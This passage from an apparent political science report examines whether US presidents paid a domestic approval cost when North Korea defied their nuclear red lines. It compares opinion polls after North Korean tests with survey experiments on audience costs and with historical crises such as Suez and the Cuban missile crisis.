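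| Missile test, 29 November | Quinnipiac University Poll | 38% (21 November) | 35% (5 December) | −3 |

The six-point fall between April and July exceeds the margin of error of about 4.9 points for a change between two polls of that size, so it is a real loss. But the timing does not link it to North Korea, because the earlier poll was taken more than ten weeks before the missile test. In between, Trump fired FBI director James Comey, a special counsel began investigating his campaign's links with Russia, and Republicans in Congress struggled with an unpopular health care bill.

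The three-point fall around the November missile test is within the margin of error. Trump's rating in the same series rose from 35 to 38 percent between 14 and 21 November, before the test, and was back at 37 percent by 12 December. Two days after the test, his former national security adviser, Michael Flynn, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI, which might also have lowered Trump's rating for a week.

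The September comparison matters most because the nuclear test followed the only explicit threat among the six statements. Trump's approval rose slightly in both polls, but other events may explain the rise. The August readings were low because they came soon after the violence at a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville and Trump's widely criticized response to it. Voters also liked how he handled two large hurricanes, with 56 percent approving in the Post-ABC poll. CNN (2017) found that 64 percent approved of the government's response, and its poll had his overall approval back at 40 percent. In the NBC poll, 71 percent backed a deal he had made with Democrats to pay for hurricane relief and keep the government open.

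A gain from the hurricanes could therefore have hidden a loss of perhaps two or three points over North Korea, but it is unlikely to have hidden a much larger one.

### How voters rated Trump on North Korea itself

Overall approval may hide opinion about a single issue, so pollsters also ask about handling approval, the share of people who approve of how a president deals with that issue. Trump's early ratings on North Korea were not especially bad. In a Gallup survey on 6–10 September 2017, days after the nuclear test, 45 percent approved of his handling of North Korea, compared with 41 percent for foreign affairs and 39 percent for immigration.

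Three weeks later, AP-NORC Center (2017), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, found 36 percent approving and 63 percent disapproving. The two organizations used different methods, so the nine-point difference in approval may not reflect a real fall. If Trump's rating did fall, the test is a less likely cause than what he said afterwards, including his threat at the United Nations to totally destroy North Korea. In the AP-NORC poll, 65 percent of Americans said his comments had made the situation worse, and 8 percent said better.

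In a July 2017 Post-ABC poll, 36 percent of Americans trusted Trump a great deal or a good amount to handle the situation with North Korea. In the September poll, after he had made his most famous threat and North Korea had ignored it, 37 percent trusted him to act responsibly in handling the situation. The wording of the question changed a little between the two polls.

Michigan Public (2017) reported that in an NPR/Ipsos poll that month, 51 percent of respondents distrusted Trump's ability to contain North Korea. One respondent, an independent voter from Tennessee, said, "I think North Korea is playing him", which is close to the reaction that audience-cost theory predicts. But he also blamed Trump's inexperience, a reason to think badly of Trump whatever he had threatened. More than eight in ten Republicans trusted Trump on the issue, and GBH (2017) noted that the partisan split in the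 poll almost exactly matched the split in his overall approval. Many people probably answered the question about North Korea according to whether they liked Trump.

De Pinto, Backus and colleagues found in *Americans uneasy about North Korea and Trump's ability to handle it* that nearly three-quarters of Americans were uneasy about the possibility of conflict and that most were uneasy about Trump's approach. They worried that he might carry out his threat. A president who has frightened people this way can lose support by making a threat and regain it by backing down.

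Trump agreed in March 2018 to meet Kim Jong Un, and they met in Singapore that June. According to MPR News' *Poll* (2018), AP-NORC found that approval of Trump's handling of relations with North Korea rose from 34 percent in October 2017 to 42 percent in March 2018 and 55 percent after the summit. The 21-point rise over eight months was well beyond the margin of error. North Korea still had all its weapons, and most Americans did not believe Kim was serious about addressing concerns over them.

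Trump's rating on North Korea rose by eight points, but his overall approval in Quinnipiac's polls rose only from 38 percent in October 2017 to 40 percent in late March 2018. An eight-point loss on North Korea would probably have barely changed his overall approval either. The comparison is rough because it uses two pollsters.

The case that Trump's policy had failed grew stronger in 2019. His second summit with Kim failed in Hanoi in February, Kim had not disarmed, and North Korea resumed tests of shorter-range missiles. But NK News' *Why, to American voters, Trump is already winning on North Korea* (2019), an opinion article, argued that polls showed voters giving Trump credit, while many experts and Democrats had dismissed his meeting with Kim on the border between the two Koreas that summer as a publicity stunt.

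By autumn 2020 that credit had shrunk. Ward (2020), in *New poll shows few Americans approve of Trump's handling of North Korea*, reports that 31 percent approved, 39 percent disapproved and 30 percent were not sure. The drop from 55 percent is smaller than it looks, because the AP-NORC figure came from a different kind of question with few undecided answers. Of the 2020 respondents with an opinion, about 44 percent approved. Some of the decline is probably real, but disappointment with the talks explains it better than anger about a threat Trump had made three years earlier, which would make the decline an incompetence cost.

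### Who accused presidents of empty words?

Reporters were the most persistent critics of the gap between what presidents said and what they did. After the first test, they confronted Bush with his 2003 promise and asked whether his warnings made him look feckless. The New York Sun's *North Korea Test Puts Bush on Defensive* quoted an earlier promise, from his 2002 State of the Union address, that the United States would not permit the most dangerous regimes to threaten it with the most destructive weapons.

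The experts and politicians in the same article mostly had a different complaint. Graham Allison, a Harvard professor and former assistant secretary of defence under Clinton, said Bush had identified the right threat but picked the wrong target by invading Iraq. He said North Korea had moved towards a bomb with hardly any response while Washington was preparing for that war. This comes close to an accusation of empty words, but his point was about attention and resources. James Baker, secretary of state under Bush's father, and Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, wanted Bush to talk to North Korea directly and did not ask him to carry out a threat.

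Republicans could also blame Clinton, as Senator John McCain did when he attributed the failure to the 1994 agreement Clinton had negotiated. When each party can blame the other's president, accusations of weakness are less likely to hurt the one in office.

In October 2006 Bush refused direct talks with North Korea, saying they had not worked under Clinton. Three months later his envoy met North Korean officials in Berlin, and in February 2007 the six-party talks produced a deal on the reactor at Yongbyon. Critics such as Baker may deserve some credit for this change. But by then Bush's party had also lost both houses of Congress and his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had resigned, so the change may owe more to the Iraq war than to anything said about North Korea.

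Congress reacted more forcefully after the fourth test, in January 2016. Members who thought Obama's policy was too passive passed a law requiring him to sanction people and firms that dealt with North Korea's weapons programme. The Senate approved it 96 to 0 and the House 408 to 2, and Obama signed it. He lost some freedom to choose his policy, a loss that approval ratings do not measure. Still, the unanimous Senate vote means his own party supported the law without treating it as a break with him.

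The clearest accusation of an empty threat came in August 2017, again from McCain. Responding to Trump's "fire and fury" threat, he said that great leaders do not threaten unless they are ready to act, and that he was not sure Trump was. North Korea had not yet defied the threat, but less than a month later it tested a nuclear device and Trump did not attack, which supported McCain's doubt. The polls in the table above show no visible effect from the accusation, even though it came from a senior senator in Trump's own party. Most Democrats had criticized the threat as reckless, so they could not easily complain when Trump did not carry it out.

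### North Korea as an election issue

A rival's best chance to use a broken promise came in 2004. Bush had said the previous year that he would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea, and his opponent, John Kerry, said in their first debate that it now had between four and seven. But Kerry mainly accused Bush of refusing to talk to North Korea for two years while it removed fuel rods and expelled inspectors. Bush replied that direct talks would take pressure off China. They argued about the format of negotiations, and Bush won the election. Voters in the national exit poll chose their most important issue from a list of seven that included terrorism, Iraq and moral values but not North Korea.

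North Korea's first nuclear test took place in 2006, four weeks before the midterm elections. The president's party lost control of both houses of Congress, but the timing alone doesn't show whether North Korea contributed to the defeat.

Democrats already led 54 to 41 percent among registered voters in the ABC/Post poll that ended on the day of the test, and 83 percent of voters called Iraq very important to their vote. If anything, the gap narrowed after the test. ABC News' *Democrats Hold the Lead, Slightly More Narrowly* (2006) attributed the remaining Democratic advantage to discontent with the war in Iraq, Bush and Congress. Pew Research Center found that the Democrats' lead among independents fell from 18 points in mid-October to 11 in early November.

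Some journalists thought the test might help the Republicans. CBS News' *The Latest Poll* observed that the test could shift attention from the party's troubles in Congress to national security, normally its strong subject, but added that the public then had a low opinion of how Republicans handled security. A week before the vote, North Korea agreed to return to negotiations, which Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported as a possible gain for Bush. The same report said that Iraq had given the Democrats a lead of 52 to 37 percent in an NBC/Wall Street Journal poll.

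Voters' stated priorities also suggest that North Korea was not a leading concern. In a Pew Research Center survey from late October, after the nuclear test, Iraq was the top issue in each of three groups of voters, chosen by 43 to 50 percent, followed by subjects such as the economy, health care and terrorism. North Korea does not appear, but respondents can only choose from the issues a pollster offers. Gallup avoided this limitation just after the July missile launches by asking Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In that poll, 2 percent mentioned North Korea, according to Gallup's *Americans Favor Diplomacy With North Korea, Not Military Action* (2006), but it was taken before the nuclear test, which was a more serious event.

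Exit polls after 2006 offered foreign policy as a single choice, so they give only an upper limit on the share of voters who considered North Korea the top issue. Foreign policy was the top issue for 5 percent of voters in 2012, 13 percent in 2016 and 4 percent in 2024, and the Middle East and Ukraine probably account for much of these figures.

Rivals still attacked presidents over North Korea. When a North Korean rocket launch ended Obama's food-aid deal in April 2012, Mitt Romney, who was about to become the Republican nominee, accused him of naive appeasement. Obama won in November. In the last debate of 2020, Joe Biden said that Trump had given legitimacy to a "thug", Kim Jong Un, and Trump answered that there had been no war. Biden won, but the pandemic and the economy decided that election. Romney attacked a concession and Biden attacked Trump's friendship with Kim, so neither was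 criticizing a president for failing to carry out a threat.

In autumn 2017, at the height of the crisis, 70 percent of Americans said North Korea was very or extremely important to them personally, compared with 56 percent for immigration and 86 percent for the economy (AP-NORC Center, 2017). The next national election was more than a year away. By the midterms of November 2018, Trump had met Kim, the tests had stopped, and the exit poll's four main issues were health care, immigration, the economy and guns.

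In 2026 Trump went further and used North Korea's arsenal as a campaign boast. At a rally in Ohio on 3 October, a month before the midterms, he said he got along well with Kim and added, "When people have 112 nuclear missiles, it's nice to get along." Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump floats Kim Jong-un meeting, but Korean envoy sees no concrete progress* notes that he had given the number as 57 in August. The higher figure is within the range of 80 to 120 weapons that Ahn Gyu-back, a former South Korean defence minister, had cited. When a reporter asked Trump four days before the rally why North Korea could have nuclear weapons and Iran could not, he replied that Kim respected and liked him and would be "fine" as long as Trump was president.

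In January 2017 Trump declared that North Korea would not get a weapon able to reach the United States. In 2026 he told a friendly crowd that it had more than a hundred nuclear missiles, and presented his good relations with its leader as an achievement. He evidently did not expect the contrast to hurt him. Supporters at a rally are the people least likely to object, so their reaction would be weak evidence of how voters in general would react.

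The midterm exit polls show no sign that it hurt him. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports NBC's finding that voters were most concerned about the economy. They preferred the Democrats on that issue and almost every other; immigration was the exception.

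## How large a penalty do survey experiments find?

In most survey experiments, a president who threatens another country and then does nothing has an approval rating 10 to 25 percentage points lower than one who stayed out from the start. No poll shows a comparable drop because of a North Korean test. The penalty in experiments shrinks, and sometimes vanishes, when the hypothetical president has a good reason for changing his mind or takes a different kind of action than people expected.

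### How the experiments work

Researchers write a short story about an international crisis and randomly assign each person one version to read. In the standard story, a foreign country invades its neighbour. One group reads that the US president said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Another group reads that he threatened to send troops if the invasion continued, that it continued, and that he sent none. The United States does not fight in either version, so the groups differ only in what the president said. Everyone then rates how he handled the situation, and the gap in approval between the groups is the audience cost.

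The group that read about no threat provides a comparison that opinion polls lack. Random assignment also avoids the selection problem, because the researcher, not the president, decides whether the scenario includes an empty threat.

Michael Tomz pioneered this design in 2004 with 1,127 American adults. The president who made an empty threat fared 16 points worse than the one who stayed out. Tomz varied the attacker's type of government, its motive and power, and the American interests at stake, so that the result would not depend on one unusual scenario. As Trager and Vavreck note, he found a larger penalty when the president started fighting and then gave up, but a display of force before any fighting did not add to the penalty for a verbal threat.

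Levy, McKoy and colleagues report in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) that 72 percent of Tomz's respondents attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another. The share drops to 61 percent after excluding those who thought he was incompetent for misreading the situation. People are not always good at explaining their own opinions, but the answers fit the theory's claim that voters dislike inconsistency.

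The comparison group does not quite match the definition of an audience cost, because its president announces that the United States will stay out instead of simply making no threat. He then keeps his word, so part of the gap may be credit for honesty. No US president was likely to announce that North Korea could test as it pleased, so a president who says nothing would be a better comparison for North Korea.

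### Stronger words, larger penalties

Trager and Vavreck tested whether the wording of a threat changes the penalty. They surveyed about 10,400 people after the November 2006 elections, a few weeks after North Korea's first nuclear test. In the scenario, a foreign government masses troops on a smaller country's border and then invades, and the president sends no troops.

Approval was 40 percent among people who read that the president had said he would stay out, 25 percent among those who read that he had said the United States "will not tolerate" the invasion, and 16 percent among those who read that he had committed the US military to stopping it. The audience cost was therefore about 15 points for the general declaration and 24 for the explicit threat. More than 700 people read each version, and the difference between the two penalties is too large to be due to chance.

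Bush used the words "will not tolerate" about North Korean weapons in 2003. Although the phrase specifies no consequence, the hypothetical president who used it in the experiment still lost 15 points. Vague language reduced the penalty but did not eliminate it, at least for a president who then did nothing.

Disapproval rose more than approval fell, from 25 percent for staying out to 46 percent after the general declaration and 61 percent after the explicit threat. About a third of the extra disapproval came from people who would otherwise have had no view either way.

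Trager and Vavreck ran another experiment in October 2008 with about 2,500 registered voters, and this time some of the stories ended in war. The president made the same explicit commitment in every story except the one in which he stayed out.

| What happened | Approval |
|---|---|
| He stayed out | 35% |
| He made the commitment and backed down | 24% |
| He fought and failed, with over 4,000 US deaths | 40% |
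| He fought and won, with over 4,000 US deaths | 55% |

The audience cost in the 2008 experiment is 11 points, less than half the penalty for the same kind of commitment in 2006. Trager and Vavreck advise against comparing the two experiments directly because they framed the situations differently. The groups were also much smaller in 2008, and the true figure for backing down could be from 17 to 30 percent.

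Still, the experiment makes the comparison they said earlier work lacked, between the cost of backing down and the political cost of war. The president did 16 points better by fighting and losing than by backing down. In the notation used earlier for when a threat is believable, *a* is 11 points and *b*, the domestic cost of fighting, is about −5 for a lost war. The negative cost means a small gain, which can't be distinguished from zero, but the 16-point gap can.

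That result applies to a conventional war in defence of an invaded country. It also relies on a story that summarises a year of fighting and more than 4,000 deaths in a few sentences. People who had lived through such a year might have judged the losing president more harshly.

### Retreats that voters forgive

In 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested whether the penalty depends on the president's reason for abandoning a threat. They told some respondents that he had backed down after receiving new information. According to Levy and colleagues, 39 percent approved of him, compared with 33 percent for a president who had stayed out. The six-point difference is not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the penalty disappeared.

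Levy and colleagues repeated this test in the summer of 2014 with 2,226 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and divided them into six groups of about 370. A president who backed down without an explanation scored 29 percent, 22 points below the 51 percent for one who stayed out. When the president who backed down cited new information that involvement was not in US interests, and military experts agreed, he scored 65 percent, 14 points above the president who stayed out.

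| Experiment | What the president did | Approval | Approval for staying out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and Vavreck, 2006 | Said he would not tolerate the invasion, did nothing | 25% | 40% | −15 |
| Trager and Vavreck, 2006 | Committed the US military, did nothing | 16% | 40% | −24 |
| Trager and Vavreck, 2008 | Committed the US military, did nothing | 24% | 35% | −11 |
| Levy and colleagues, 2014 | Threatened to send troops, sent none | 29% | 51% | −22 |
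| Levy and colleagues, 2014 | The same, citing new information | 65% | 51% | +14 |
| Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012 | The same, citing new information | 39% | 33% | +6 |

The comparison favours the president who changed his mind. Readers of his story learn that military experts thought the United States should keep out, while readers of the story in which the president stayed out from the start are not told this and may wonder whether he was right. A fairer test would give both presidents the experts' support, and the 14-point reward might then disappear.

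An excuse without new facts does not seem to reduce the penalty, and voters appear to want evidence that something changed after the president spoke. The president in Trager and Vavreck's experiment explained that using force was not in American interests at the time and that he would use diplomatic pressure to end the occupation, but this did not reduce the penalty. Levy and colleagues later tested new intelligence and the agreement of military experts separately, and found that each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more.

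Respondents also dislike it when a president promises to stay out and then goes to war, which Levy and colleagues call "backing in". In their experiment, a president who did this scored 41 percent, 12 points below one who threatened war and fought. When he cited new information, the gap narrowed to two points, within the margin of error.

The penalty for backing in may be smaller than the 22 points for backing down because voters assume a president who changes his mind and goes to war has learned something new. Respondents who had read nothing about new information were eight points more likely to think the president had some when he backed in. Levy and colleagues also suggest that a promise to stay out sounds less definite than a threat, since people may hear it as a promise to stay out for now.

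### What are voters punishing?

A voter who disapproves of a president for making an empty threat may object to the threat itself or to the failure to carry it out. The standard comparison combines the two objections. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) separates them into a belligerence cost, which is the loss from threatening force at all, and an inconsistency cost, which is the remaining loss from not following through.

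To measure each part they need a story in which the president makes a threat and carries it out. The difference in approval between staying out and fighting is the belligerence cost. The difference between fighting and backing down is the inconsistency cost. The two add up to the whole audience cost. On Kertzer and Brutger's seven-point approval scale, the original American results were:

*−0.56 (belligerence) + −0.80 (inconsistency) = −1.36 (audience cost)*

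About 40 percent of the penalty was therefore for having threatened force.

The split matters for Fearon's two claims about threats. A leader deciding whether to bluff has to weigh the full 1.36 points. Once he has made the threat, he loses 0.56 whether he fights or backs down, so only the remaining 0.80 can push him towards war. An experiment that reports only the total will overstate how tightly a threat ties a leader's hands if voters punish belligerence, and understate it if they reward belligerence.

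The figures from Levy and colleagues can be split the same way. Approval was 51 percent for staying out, 53 percent for threatening and fighting, and 29 percent for threatening and backing down. Approval was thus 2 points higher for fighting than for staying out (the belligerence reward) and 24 points lower for backing down than for fighting (the inconsistency cost), for a net loss of 22 points.

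This arithmetic has a weakness. A president who fights differs from one who backs down both because he is consistent and because the country is at war, and some people approve of him because they wanted the war. The backing-in story helps to remove this problem by allowing comparisons in which the outcome is the same. Having made a threat lowers approval by 22 points when the United States does not fight and raises it by 12 points when it does.

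If voters punish a mismatch between words and deeds equally whether a president backs down or backs in, the inconsistency cost is the average of 22 and 12, or 17 points. The remaining 5 of the 22 points are for having made the threat. If voters are more willing to excuse a president who backs in, as Levy and colleagues suspect, the inconsistency cost of backing down is more than 17 points. Either way, inconsistency accounts for most of the penalty in this sample.

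But voters may object to inconsistency because it makes a leader look foolish. Nomikos and Sambanis, in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), question the evidence that people punish empty threats to protect the nation's honour. They argue that the stories used in earlier experiments combined several mechanisms, and they attribute most of the penalty to incompetence costs. In the standard story, the president wants to stop an invasion, chooses a method that does not work and has no answer when it fails, so even a voter who cared nothing for consistency could think badly of him.

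Nomikos and Sambanis use foreign leaders as a placebo test. An empty threat by another country's leader does not put American honour at stake, so Americans who think less of that leader must have a different reason, such as doubt about his ability.

The new-information results also support the explanation that people punish apparent incompetence. A president who changes course after learning something new has broken his word as much as one who gives no reason, but he looks sensible, and the penalty disappears. If people objected to inconsistency itself, some of the penalty should remain.

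When Levy and colleagues asked respondents about their motives, they found instead that concern about whether other countries would believe future US threats and promises was important in explaining the penalty, while ratings of the president's competence had a more limited and uneven effect. Levendusky and Horowitz, however, had found that competence mattered a good deal. Such questions are weak evidence either way, because researchers randomly assign the story but not the motives, and someone who dislikes the president's conduct is likely to rate him poorly on competence, credibility and anything else the survey asks about.

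The disagreement affects how far the experiments apply to North Korea. A test is a failure for the president if voters thought he could stop the tests, but it reveals little about his ability if they thought nobody could.

### Do the results hold up?

In early 2023, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) repeated Kertzer and Brutger's experiment simultaneously in seven democracies: Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. About 2,000 people in each country read one of the two stories used to measure the audience cost. The researchers published their analysis plan before collecting data, which made it harder to report only favorable results. Backing down lowered approval in every country.

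The supplement to *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* lists the size of each effect on the seven-point scale. Positive figures for belligerence mean people preferred the president who threatened and fought to the one who stayed out.

| Country | Belligerence | Inconsistency | Audience cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
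| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| All seven | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |
| Original US experiment | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |

The audience cost appeared again, but it was only about half as large as in the original experiment. The original estimate came from 451 people, and small experiments often produce estimates that are too large. The 0.64-point cost in the new American sample is a moderate effect, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's ratings were spread). Bassan-Nygate and colleagues caution that they designed the study to check the direction of the effects, not to compare their sizes between countries.

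The belligerence cost did not hold across countries. Germans and Israelis punished the president for threatening and fighting, but Indians, Nigerians and Americans rewarded him, and the average for all seven countries is indistinguishable from zero. Americans had punished him in the original experiment. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that US involvement in the war in Ukraine had made intervention more popular and staying out less popular. A belligerence cost may therefore reflect the public mood at the time as much as any lasting feature of a country's voters.

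Much of the variation comes from differences between individuals. Kertzer and Brutger found that doves punish belligerence and hawks reward it, and the new data show the same pattern. An equation in the supplement relates each part of the penalty to a person's hawkishness, measured from 1 to 5. For the strongest doves, it predicts a belligerence cost of 0.46 points and an inconsistency cost of 0.39, for a total penalty of 0.85. For the strongest hawks, it predicts a belligerence reward of 0.90 and an inconsistency cost of 1.35, which leaves a penalty of 0.45.

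Doves dislike the threat and hawks dislike the retreat, but both think less of a president who bluffed than of one who stayed out, so a president cannot rely on either group to avoid an audience cost. The remaining difference between 0.85 and 0.45 is too uncertain to support a conclusion, because a direct test found no clear relationship between hawkishness and the total penalty.

### An empty nuclear threat against North Korea

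The experiments so far concern an unnamed country that invades its neighbour. In a study published in 2023, 1,001 American adults considered a hypothetical crisis with North Korea. The study tested the political scientist Scott Sagan's 2000 argument about the "commitment trap". The United States had a policy of warning vaguely that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a chemical or biological attack. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, President George H. W. Bush told Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price". Sagan feared that if such a warning failed, a president would feel he had to use nuclear weapons to protect his reputation at home and abroad.

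Participants read a tweet from a fictional President Smith about intelligence that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. One group saw only this announcement. In a second version, Smith added that the American response would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" and that all military options would be on the table. In a third, he threatened to strike back with the US nuclear arsenal. Two days later in the story, North Korea attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 US troops. Smith then ordered a military response, which was nuclear for half the participants and non-nuclear for the rest.

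When Smith used conventional weapons, participants who had read the ambiguous threat, which did not name nuclear weapons, approved of him about as much as those who had read no threat. Those who had read the explicit nuclear threat approved of him significantly less.

After the ambiguous threat, participants approved significantly less of a nuclear response than of a conventional one. Neither threat made people more likely to want a nuclear strike. If the president is concerned only about voters, the commitment trap gives him no reason to use nuclear weapons, because he loses more support by doing what he hinted at than by not doing it.

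To test whether the penalty was missing because people did not notice the hint, the researchers asked another 151 people how likely various responses were after each threat. These respondents rated nuclear use only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the ambiguous one, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that the public notices the hint but does not treat it as a promise. That is plausible, although a survey of 151 people could have missed a moderate difference.

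The finding of no penalty needs similar caution. The comparison of threats followed by a conventional response rests on 476 people, or about 160 for each threat. If their ratings were as spread out as those of Americans in the seven-country study, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 0.4 points, nearly two-thirds of the average audience cost in that study. The comparison could therefore miss a small penalty for the ambiguous threat.

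Trager and Vavreck found a 15-point penalty even though the "will not tolerate" statement in their experiment named no weapon. The results most likely differ because of what the president did next. Trager and Vavreck's president did nothing while a country fell, whereas President Smith struck back at North Korea with conventional forces, which could count as the overwhelming response he had promised. Susan Martin made this point in a 2001 reply to Sagan, arguing that a country damages its reputation by failing to punish, not by its choice of punishment.

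In 2019, Erik Lin-Greenberg also found in experiments that leaders who had made an explicit threat could reduce the audience cost by doing something milder, such as launching air strikes or imposing sanctions after threatening a full invasion. He called this "backing up". A conventional strike after an ambiguous nuclear threat seems to have removed the audience cost altogether.

It is unknown whether sanctions alone would do as much for an ambiguous threat against North Korea. The president in the 2023 experiment always used force, because the researchers thought it unrealistic for him to do nothing after 650 American deaths. A nuclear test kills nobody, and a president who responds to one with sanctions is somewhere between Smith and Trager and Vavreck's president, who did nothing.

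### Does it matter which party the president belongs to?

Unlike the fictional President Smith, real presidents have records and opponents. Voters who already support a president may excuse him for an empty threat, and those who oppose him may have no approval left to withdraw. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf tested this in *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019). They ran their experiment during the transition after the 2016 election, a few months before Donald Trump made real threats against North Korea, and varied whether the leader was Trump, Barack Obama or simply "the president". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump about equally for backing down.

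Trager and Vavreck found that the president's party made no difference to the basic audience cost. Whether the opposition in Congress supported or criticized him made no measurable difference either.

Party still had a large effect on how people judged the president. In Trager and Vavreck's 2008 experiment, 56 percent of Democrats approved of a Democratic president who stayed out of the crisis, but only 17 percent approved of a Republican who did the same. That 39-point gap is larger than any audience cost in these studies. The penalty for an empty threat may be similar for both parties, but the opinions people already hold affect approval much more.

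Independents have less party loyalty, but 65 percent of them disapproved of a Democrat who stayed out, compared with 23 percent for a Republican who did the same. Trager and Vavreck think that voters already suspect Democrats of avoiding war by habit, and so trust a Republican's decision to stay out. Only 47 independents were surveyed, so the exact percentages mean little.

### From the vignette to the voter

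In all these experiments, the researchers make sure that participants know about the threat. The standard story is a few sentences long, and one of them describes the threat. Trager and Vavreck also listed the main facts at the top of every page that asked for an opinion, so that participants would be less likely to forget them. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues admitted only people who passed attention checks. These are sensible ways to measure what people think of an empty threat, but they don't show how many people would have heard of it outside an experiment.

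If an empty threat lowers a president's rating for handling a crisis by 15 points among people who notice it, and only one voter in three does, the rating falls by 5 points among all voters. Overall approval moves less, as it did when Trump gained eight points on North Korea and only about two overall. At that ratio, a 5-point loss on the crisis would lower the president's overall approval by a little over one point, far too little for a single pair of polls to detect. The one-in-three share is invented, but the example shows how a large penalty in an experiment and no visible change in the polls can both be accurate.

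Snyder and Borghard made a broader version of this complaint in 2011, writing that supporters of the theory had shown very little evidence of the mechanism in real crises "as opposed to simulated" ones. Later experiments have greatly improved the simulated evidence, but they don't provide the missing evidence from real crises.

Participants in these experiments also give their rating minutes after reading the story, before they have heard a news report, a rival politician or the president's own defence. Real voters have weeks to forget the threat or hear someone explain it away. Trager and Vavreck expect that the reactions of politicians and the media would make a president's control over the penalty less precise than it appears in their results.

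The stories also contain only one episode, in which the president makes a threat, the other side defies him and the crisis ends. Participants are not told that three earlier presidents said much the same thing to the same country and that it went ahead each time. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the public gets used to empty threats and penalizes the sixth less than the first.

Most of the stories also concern an invasion, in which a threat has an obvious meaning and a deadline. If the president said he would send troops and the neighbour falls without them, he has broken his word. When a country is building weapons, there is no clear point at which he has done so, because he can always say he is still working on it. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would suit North Korea best, in which the president calls a nuclear test unacceptable, the test takes place, and he responds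 with sanctions.

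## Why did the North Korea statements cost so little?

Survey respondents rate a president 10 to 25 points lower for an empty threat, yet approval ratings barely moved when North Korea tested its weapons. Snyder and Borghard offered an explanation for this kind of gap in 2011, arguing that real crises rarely meet the conditions under which voters would punish a bluff. Their reasons explain part of the North Korean record, though two of them explain something other than the lack of a penalty.

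### What happened to leaders who bluffed

Snyder and Borghard used process tracing, following the speeches, documents and polls of a crisis step by step to see whether a supposed cause was at work. They reviewed the international crises since 1945, 54 of which involved the United States, and chose the ones that should have been most favorable to the theory. The most convincing evidence would have been a public that opposed military action before the threat and then punished the leader for not taking it, but they found no clear case of this.

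The Suez crisis of 1956 came closest to a pure test of audience costs. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal, Britain and France gave Egypt 12 hours to pull its forces back and let theirs in. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields, landed a small force and stopped within days, after Washington threatened to block Britain's access to dollars. In August, 59 percent of Britons had approved of the government's handling of the dispute, and just after the ceasefire 53 percent agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled it. The questions differed, so the government may have lost a little support, but not much. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, though some hawks in his party may have encouraged him to go. The Conservatives won a bigger majority in 1959. In France, satisfaction with the prime minister, Guy Mollet,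 rose from 29 to 39 percent.

Jimmy Carter lost support during the Iran hostage crisis. After Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, his approval rose from 32 to 61 percent in about a month. By January, 58 percent of Americans wanted stronger action. In April he said that military action was the only step left if sanctions failed, then launched a rescue mission, aborted it and used no further force. In June, 74 percent rated his handling of the crisis negatively. Snyder and Borghard searched newspapers up to February 1981 and found no direct complaint that he had threatened Iran and not followed through. People thought he was weak, as many had before he threatened anything. But pollsters never asked about the gap between his threat and his actions, so part of the lost support could have been an audience cost.

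Snyder and Borghard argue that Jawaharlal Nehru was a hawk throughout India's border dispute with China, which led to war in 1962. Some historians think instead that he was unable to compromise because of the anger aroused by his uncompromising letters to Beijing, which he published in 1959. But public interest in the border had already faded when he ordered troops forward at the end of 1960.

The Cuban missile crisis provides the best evidence that a president worried about an empty threat. In September 1962 John F. Kennedy warned Moscow against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. On 16 October, knowing the missiles were there, he told his advisers he should have said in September that the United States didn't care. Since he had said it would not accept them, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks, though he may have meant the risks abroad. He also agreed with his brother Robert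 that Congress would have impeached him had he not acted. But a hawkish public had pushed him into the September warning, and Snyder and Borghard think it would have punished inaction whatever he had said.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012 from crises between great powers. According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he chose crises that ended without war and in which at least one side was a democracy. His sample therefore misses crises that, in Fearon's model, end in war because both leaders have locked themselves in.

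Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, summarizes Trachtenberg's argument that democratic leaders avoid statements that would commit them, that opponents ignore such statements, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev found a counterexample among Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling with threats over Morocco. Germany then settled, and its government suffered serious political damage because people saw the settlement as a humiliating defeat. So leaders can be punished for backing down, at least when they have roused a public that wants them to win.

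### Vague wording

Five of the six main red lines for North Korea left the response open, as leaders' threats usually do. Snyder and Borghard cite a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Warnings of "grave consequences" were far more common than threats of specific military action. Bush used almost the same phrase in 2006 when he warned North Korea against transferring nuclear weapons.

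A leader who has given a vague warning can say that the opponent did something slightly different from what he warned against, that a limited response was the one he had in mind, or that the response is still to come. Bush relied on delay when he said after the first nuclear test that his 2003 statement still stood, so he had not clearly broken his word on any particular day.

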